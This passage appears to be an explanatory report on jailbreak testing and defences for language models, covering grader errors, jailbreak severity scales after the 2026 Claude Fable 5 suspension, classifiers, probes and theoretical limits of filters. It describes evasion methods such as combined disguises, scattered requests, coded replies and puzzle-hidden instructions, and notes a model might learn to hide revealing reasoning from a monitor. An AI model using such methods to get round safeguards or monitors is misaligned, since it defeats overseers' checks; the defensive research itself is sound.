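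The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, because it was a model trained to refuse some requests. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and counted 167 as successful attacks. Treating every refusal to grade as a failed attack would have lowered the success rate against undefended Vicuna from 74% to 66%.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without knowing the grader's verdicts. The sample was weighted towards difficult cases: 341 answers on which the five verdicts had split, 197 that the grader had declined to judge, and 80 chosen at random from those with unanimous verdicts. The researcher counted 494 successes and the automated graders counted 402, with 342 in common. The graders therefore missed 152 of the researcher's successes and counted 60 answers that the researcher did not.

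The annotator disagreed with 17 of the 80 unanimous verdicts, which suggests that repeating a grader's judgement makes it more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The annotator can also be wrong, and gave the same label as before on 93% of the 124 answers judged a second time. Using the annotator's labels raised success rates by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard. That is too little to explain the difference between 74% for the undefended model and 3% for the guard model, but it could reverse the order of two safeguards with similar rates.

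Graders can err in either direction. FAR.AI's graders missed nearly a quarter of the successes in their validation sample, and a hand check in the study of grammatical mood also found that most errors were missed successes. MLCommons's graders, however, tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A tester therefore can't correct a success rate by assuming that graders generally miss successes.

### Grading a disguised answer

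An answer that uses the same disguised wording as the request may be harder to grade than a plain one. If the library's chatbot replies "The gardener made it vanish", a grader that sees only the reply may not recognise it as the novel's ending. This is an inference, as no published study appears to compare graders on plain and disguised versions of the same harmful answers. The nearest evidence is that models missed many false claims about COVID-19 when code words replaced the key words.

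Graders could also overstate harm. A grader might treat menacing imagery as harmful even if the answer contains nothing usable, or give a high score to a confident answer that misunderstood the question. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which common graders produced false positives on meaningless or invented answers, and they suggest that jailbreaks made of odd characters may produce more of these answers. People largely agreed with the graders in the poetry study, which is some reassurance, but a request in verse can still get an answer in plain prose.

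Grading errors of this kind would distort a test of composition. Suppose that plain and disguised requests both succeed 50% of the time, and that the grader makes no false alarms but catches 90% of successful answers to plain requests and 60% of those to disguised ones. The observed success rates would be 45% and 30%, so the disguise would seem to make requests less likely to succeed. The grader may also miss the same answers as an output check, because both are often language models that judge the same text. The test would then overlook some of the answers that the safeguards let through.

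Testers could check whether a grader misses disguised content by asking people to write the same harmless fact in plain and disguised forms, then measuring how often the grader recognises it in each. They could also give the grader the original, undisguised request with the answer, so that it can check whether the answer contains what was requested.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A success rate counts every answer above the threshold equally, although some answers are far more dangerous than others. Developers began working on a shared severity scale after the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to the model in that dispute over an alleged narrow jailbreak.

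Satter (2026) describes the order slightly differently in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*. In this account, the government told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals over alleged national security concerns. Anthropic then had to disable the model, which Satter calls a version of Mythos, so the order affected more users than it covered.

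In its post on Fable 5's safeguards after the relaunch, Anthropic presents the episode partly as a problem of classification, arguing that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It wants to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't, but it considers finding easier flaws useful to defenders.

Fable 5's classifiers block many low-risk and some harmless requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger than for earlier models. A jailbreak that gets only these requests answered defeats a safeguard but gives an attacker very little. Anthropic has an interest in distinguishing between defeating a safeguard and helping an attacker, since the distinction makes some jailbreaks of its own model look less serious.

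### Two scales for severity

When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would return, it also proposed an industry-wide scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. (CVSS is the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws.) By 3 July the company had published a draft, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes as a way to help companies and governments discuss the risks.

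The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four factors and adds the scores to get an initial level, which can then be raised but not lowered.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the framework scores four similar factors from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

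| Factor | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: no gain over existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: no gain over existing tools or models. 3: abilities similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more targets or tasks | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
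| Ease of use | Higher: needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0: needs expert steering. 3: a novice can run an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or remains confidential. Full score: public, or nearly as easy to find | 0: needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

Capability gain matters most in both. In Anthropic's draft, if it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. For example, if every newspaper review of the library's novel has named the gardener, a trick that gets the ending out of the chatbot still defeats the library's filters, but it reveals nothing that readers couldn't easily find elsewhere. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with it.

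The baseline for severity rises as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings therefore need dates, and a lower rating may reflect only improvements in other tools.

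The two frameworks define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with what experts can do, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that restores every ability of a mediocre model would presumably score zero rather than 3, because existing tools do as well. On either scale, a disguise that degrades the model's answers should lower the score.

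Neither framework appears to score what a particular deployed system can access. According to Kumari, Microsoft argues that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. The same jailbreak may do little harm in a chatbot that only writes text, but much more in an agent that can read a company's files.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

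Both scales give a universal jailbreak a higher score for breadth than one that works on a single target. Anthropic reasons that a broad technique lets an attacker repeat an attack at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. The Forum's top score requires success in only two unrelated kinds of attack, whereas FAR.AI requires success on about three quarters of the requests in one domain. A jailbreak could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

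Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the final severity level if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. A jailbreak that worked once in 500 attempts would barely affect a success rate, but that one answer could justify a high rating.

The rule leaves much to the assessor's judgement, and the assessor is often the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade reported jailbreaks themselves, usually with unpublished criteria, and have reason to understate their severity. They support Anthropic's draft but want the same approach for other kinds of harm, with appeals to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading.

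### Combinations of public techniques

Neither framework appears to score novelty separately, so neither automatically rates a new technique as more serious than a combination of known ones. Novelty mainly affects the score for ease of discovery, where both frameworks give public techniques the highest score. A combination is harder to score because its parts may all be public while the effective combination is not.

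The wording of both frameworks suggests that an assessor should score how hard the working combination is to find. FAR.AI's random search combined mostly public techniques and did not find a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. If some combination of those techniques is one, it could score low on discovery despite using public techniques. An assessor who scored only the individual techniques would give it full marks for discovery and rate it as more severe.

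Once someone publishes the combination, its discovery score should rise to the maximum, even though the technique has not changed. Secrecy can therefore keep a rating down, but under Anthropic's draft, secrecy counts only when the person who found the jailbreak is trustworthy.

Anthropic's draft also allows a higher level when a jailbreak links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. This is the closest either framework comes to recognising composition. It would cover two reported weaknesses that are minor separately but serious together, but it may not cover a change of grammar and a change of wording that nobody has reported as separate findings. An assessor could avoid this problem by rating the composed message as a single jailbreak. That message would probably score high for ease of use, since most people can write a past-tense question with a euphemism, but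 its capability gain and breadth would have to be measured.

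## Defences against combined changes

The question "I wonder whether the detective had worked out who made the canvas vanish" gets past both of the library's input filters and still draws an answer from the chatbot. The library could rewrite such questions in plainer words before the filters check them, train the filters on similar questions, or check the chatbot's reply. Developers of commercial models have the same options, and can also watch for people who keep trying or train the answering model to infer what a user wants.

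### Restoring the plain form

Normalisation means rewriting a message in a plainer form before a safeguard checks it. Software can repair altered spellings, decode common encodings and translate the text into the language the filter handles best. A language model can then rewrite the result as a direct question or command. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend that filters be able to interpret common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and that they take the earlier conversation into account.

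Spelling repair and translation do not change the library's question, because it is already in correctly spelled English. A paraphrase that undoes only the grammatical change gives "Who made the canvas vanish?", which the word list allows and the classifier may or may not block. The normaliser must also replace the euphemistic wording to produce "Who stole the painting?", which both filters block. Replacing only part of that wording can be enough, since "Who stole the canvas?" already matches the word list.

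Code words are probably the hardest change for a normaliser to undo. GPT-4o-mini restored only 40% of them in the experiment by Fillies and colleagues. A normaliser that restored code words at that rate and undid changes of grammar 95% of the time would fully restore 38% of messages with both changes, assuming the two steps were independent. Newer models should do better, but the same progress lets the answering model understand more heavily disguised messages. A message can still get through whenever the answering model can interpret it and the normaliser can't.

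Normalisation requires an extra model call per message and introduces errors. A paraphrase may leave out the harmful part of a request, so the filter should check the original as well. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless originals and 2% of harmless paraphrases, a system that blocks a message when either version is flagged will refuse between 2% and 4% of harmless messages. A normaliser that has learned that "the redecoration" means the theft might also block a reader who asks when the library's actual redecoration will finish.

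A stricter design passes only the plain copy to the answering model, so that its trained refusal works on familiar text. But a user who wanted help with a poem would lose the verse, and rewriting can drop details that the answer needs. No published study appears to have measured either design on composed messages. The closest result comes from the study of seven safeguards around Vicuna, in which a vote over altered copies of the prompt lowered attack success only modestly and more than doubled false refusals. That defence did not try to make prompts plainer, so its results give little evidence of how well normalisation would work.

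### Training on combinations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) was an early project to train models on combined tactics. The researchers started from 16,854 messages in public chat logs that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of evasion tactics in these messages, about six per message, and the team grouped them into about 5,700 kinds. Prompts from three public safety-training datasets contained only about two each. The selection exaggerates the contrast, because the first group contained only messages that had worked on that model. The data still show that people combine tactics without being told to, and that public training data contained few such messages.

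The team then had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using several tactics at once. Two classifiers discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. The dataset has 262,000 prompt-response pairs, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised versions. The disguised harmless requests are meant to keep a model from learning to refuse a request just because its wording is unusual. In the library example, such a request might be "I wonder whether the caretaker had worked out who made the biscuits vanish."

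Training on plain examples alone made models safer on disguised requests, and training on disguised examples alone made them safer on plain ones, but training on both worked best. Adding more safety data further improved safety without reducing the models' general abilities. The need for plain examples fits the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, in which safety training on mixed grammatical forms weakened the refusal of plain commands. But comparing plain with disguised examples cannot show whether models need training on combinations of tactics or would do as well after training on each tactic separately.

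Anthropic includes combined changes in the training data for its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and applies known jailbreaks, separately and in combination. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Because the rules are in ordinary language, the developer can quickly extend them to a new kind of harm and generate new examples.

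No training set can cover every combination. The 100 pairs of grammatical forms and camouflage in the earlier example are manageable, but adding ten ways of framing the request would produce 1,000 triples. Timm and colleagues suggest that their method of composing attacks at random could produce millions of prompts for developing safeguards, but a million prompts would cover less than 1% of the combinations their toolkit allows. Training therefore has to produce a classifier that also works on combinations missing from the training set.

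To test whether a classifier has merely learned particular pairs, developers could train it on 50 of the 100 pairs and test it on the rest. A much worse result on the second half would suggest that it has. A harder test holds back every pair that includes one grammatical form, since a random half of the pairs would almost certainly include each form.

The library's classifier could fail on the question about the canvas even after training on embedded questions with ordinary vocabulary and direct questions with euphemisms. Training it on questions that are both embedded and euphemistic would give it a better chance. If it succeeded, it would score the question high enough to block it, but would not produce a plain version.

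### Judging the answer and the exchange

Sharma and colleagues built a prompt classifier and an answer classifier, which Anthropic's exchange classifier later replaced. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold. The team also trained the prompt classifier to block messages that try to set up a code with the model, because a coded reply may make no sense without the question.

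Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to meet that standard, but the team traced the result to a software fault that had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype also refused far more requests than would be acceptable in a public product.

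A later, more practical version refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The test included new kinds of jailbreak, but the overall figure does not separate single changes from combinations.

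Cunningham and colleagues later found two ways to evade the paired classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, or have the model answer in substituted terms that could be understood only when read with the question. They responded to both with the exchange classifier. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining the pieces in its answer.

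In the library example, the answer check is enough if the chatbot replies plainly that the gardener stole the painting, but it misses the disguised reply "The gardener made it vanish". An exchange classifier could catch that reply because it also processes the question, and could detect that the reply identifies who made a canvas disappear. Neither method has to undo the disguise in the question before the model answers.

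The next table compares the four systems that the Anthropic team tested. An attack counts as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk weaknesses | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
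| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the security gain from the last step is less certain. If the final system were exactly as weak as the two-stage cascade, testers would still find at most one weakness in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the first system's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. The improvement in refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is also smaller when measured against the team's own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%.

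Time spent searching is another measure of difficulty. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Testers found none on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

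The probe in the final system adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

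On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. This is evidence for choosing a second layer that relies on different information. The team picked the weights using the same test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

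### Reasoning about what the user wants

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can restate a disguised request in plain words. The library's chatbot might write, "This reader is asking who stole the painting," and then apply the rule against revealing the ending. Because the answering model does this normalisation itself, there is no mismatch between the model that decodes the request and the one that judges it.

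Deliberative alignment, a training method from OpenAI, teaches a model to reason explicitly about its rules before acting. Timm and colleagues recommend it for resolving conflicts between instructions, so that a user cannot switch off a developer's rule. They also say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more opportunity to detect a suspicious framing.

Their leaderboard did not run one model at several reasoning levels to test this, but its results show that reasoning is not enough. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest available levels, yet the expert's attacks included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each. They included none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the first screen ran those models at a medium level. Differences between the developers' safeguards mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

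Timm and colleagues also asked the models whether the undisguised requests in their test were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, where the outside specialists had disagreed most, every model classified almost every request as harmful. The models' failures under attack therefore don't come from an inability to recognise harmful requests when they are stated plainly. An attack has to hide the harmful request or get the model to answer despite recognising it, and restating the request in plain words helps mainly against attacks that hide it.

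Developers can add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The reasoning may reveal that the model is about to comply even when the answer will be in code, because it need not follow a user's instructions about style. Reasoning takes time and computing power even on harmless messages. Using the monitor's verdicts for training is also risky, since the model could learn to leave the revealing steps out of its reasoning while still giving the answer.

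### Watching for repeated attempts

An attacker usually fails many times before finding a combination that works, and account monitoring uses those failures to identify attackers. Suppose that one combination in 1,000 works, half of the failed attempts raise a flag, and the developer suspends an account after 20 flags. An attacker then gets about 40 attempts per account and needs about 25 accounts on average. If only 5% of failures raise a flag, each account lasts for about 400 attempts, and two or three accounts are enough. Monitoring therefore works best when other layers flag most failed attempts, even if they miss the successful one. Attackers can also do part of their searching on an open-weight model, where the developer can't monitor their attempts.

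Monitoring requires records of what people asked. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* explains that members of its access programme for security work must let the company retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations with an existing exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can take part without retention. An exemption protects privacy but leaves the company less to review afterwards.

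Developers can shorten the useful life of a jailbreak by patching against it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. This jailbreak led to the model's suspension in June. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

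The patch made the classifiers flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It may also have added little security, because Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, and it is unclear how well the classifier handles variations. That uncertainty matters especially for messages that combine several changes, because an attacker whose combination stops working can replace one part and keep the rest.

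Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. For other reports, it proposes to use the severity score to guide its response.

### How Fable 5 sorts cyber requests

Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests by what the user could do with the answer. Mitchell describes the possible responses as allow, monitor or block. The table follows the four categories that Anthropic published after the model's return.

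| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
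| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from occasional errors |

Prohibited and high-risk requests overlap in technique because security professionals use many of the same methods as attackers. For high-risk requests, legitimate work differs from an attack mainly in who is asking and what they are authorised to do. The text of a message is poor evidence of either, so Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk category for now. It also continues monitoring after the model has answered, looking for patterns of misuse across past requests.

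Because of the safety margin, a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Disguising a dangerous request therefore doesn't help the attacker if the result still looks doubtful, but it might if the result looks like ordinary debugging. When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm often means a weaker answer instead of none.

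Anthropic was stricter still in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model later answered it normally. Blocking a whole subject defeats many disguises, since the attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose, but it also blocks students' homework questions.

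### Testing defences on combinations

Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations of techniques, because jailbreaks are often more effective in combination. They recommend including several languages, encoded text, images, longer conversations and tasks with tools. They also recommend turning each jailbreak that testers discover into a template for later tests. Developers can use the template to check whether a patch blocks a whole family of messages or only the one originally reported.

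Testing changes one at a time can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives the library's plain question a score of 0.95, and each change in a message divides the odds of harm by five.

| Changes in the message | Score | Blocking above 0.5 | Blocking above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.79 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.43 | Passed | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.13 | Passed | Passed |

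If the library tested only single changes, it would measure an attack success rate of zero at either threshold. It would not learn that the first threshold fails against two combined changes and the stricter second one against three. It might choose the first because it blocks fewer harmless questions. Publishing the scores along with the verdicts would help, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 is a warning even though the message is still blocked.

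Training can hide the same weakness. If a developer trains a classifier on examples of each single change and then tests it on the same changes, the test measures only how well the classifier learned those changes. The held-back pairs described earlier would be a better test. Each pair also needs a harmless counterpart, such as the question about the biscuits, because a classifier could pass every test of harmful combinations by blocking all unusual prose.

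### What a weaker filter cannot recognise

Better testing and training can narrow the gap between a filter and the model it guards, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that they can always close it. *LLM Censorship* (2023) asks in its full title whether restricting a model is a machine learning challenge or a computer security problem. The difference matters because a better average score may be enough in machine learning, whereas a security system has to withstand someone who searches for the cases where it fails.

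Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit of this kind for filters on prompts. Their main result has four premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
- Its designers can send the model prompts while building the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings.
- The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, which come in a great many varieties.
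- Time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool, exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number N. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows the two prime numbers that multiply to N and can use them to take a shortcut.

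The proof hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in choices between words that would be equally plausible in an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, and under the cryptographic assumption it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. In the library example, a reader might send a crossword whose solution is the question "Who stole the painting?" If the chatbot can solve crosswords and the filters can't, the library has to block every crossword or let this one through. The real construction is stronger because nothing reveals that the prompt contains a puzzle.

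The first premise would not hold for a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need about as much computation as the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Two further results cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, roughly any practical filter, even if it is much slower than the model. These results assume instead that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key built into it, so they apply to a model that someone has designed to cooperate with the attacker.

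The team proves a similar limit for filters that judge the prompt and the answer together, even when the filters have more computing time than the model. The result concerns cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The team notes that a filter is trivial to build when the harm in an answer is easy to identify. A filter can easily catch a reply that gives away the ending of the library's novel in plain words, but detection is much harder if the reply is disguised.

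Normalising prompts by rewriting them also has a limit, which Ball and colleagues derive from work on watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to carry a harmful instruction through a filter that makes only those edits. Paraphrasing every message would therefore not guarantee safety, though the strength of this result depends on how robust watermarks can be.

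These theorems all prove that hard cases exist, but not that any commercial model contains one, and the paper concedes that the models in its main proof behave in a contrived way. It argues that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as with a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed only of theoretical interest before a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

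That is a fair warning about guarantees, but it does not explain the failures in earlier experiments. A past-tense question with a euphemism is not encrypted, and a small classifier could learn to recognise many such questions. Better training should help a great deal before the theoretical limit matters. The main theorem also does not cover probes, because they use the model's internal activations, so it leaves open whether they would catch what a text filter must miss.

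Imperfect filters are useful in practice because they make attacks take more effort. Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make serious ones require a lot of effort and to find them before malicious users do. Timm and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They found Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safeguards much more robust than earlier ones, and attribute the strongest results in their test to the two companies' work on layered defences over more than a year.

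This argument is weaker if people share jailbreaks. The first attacker may need 100 hours to find a combination, but anyone who receives a copy needs almost no time. The filter's benefit then depends on how quickly the developer responds. If the combination works for 30 days, the first attacker has searched for about 3 hours per day of access, compared with 50 hours if the developer blocks it after 2 days. The benefit lasts only if the patch also covers close variations, because otherwise the next search will be much shorter.
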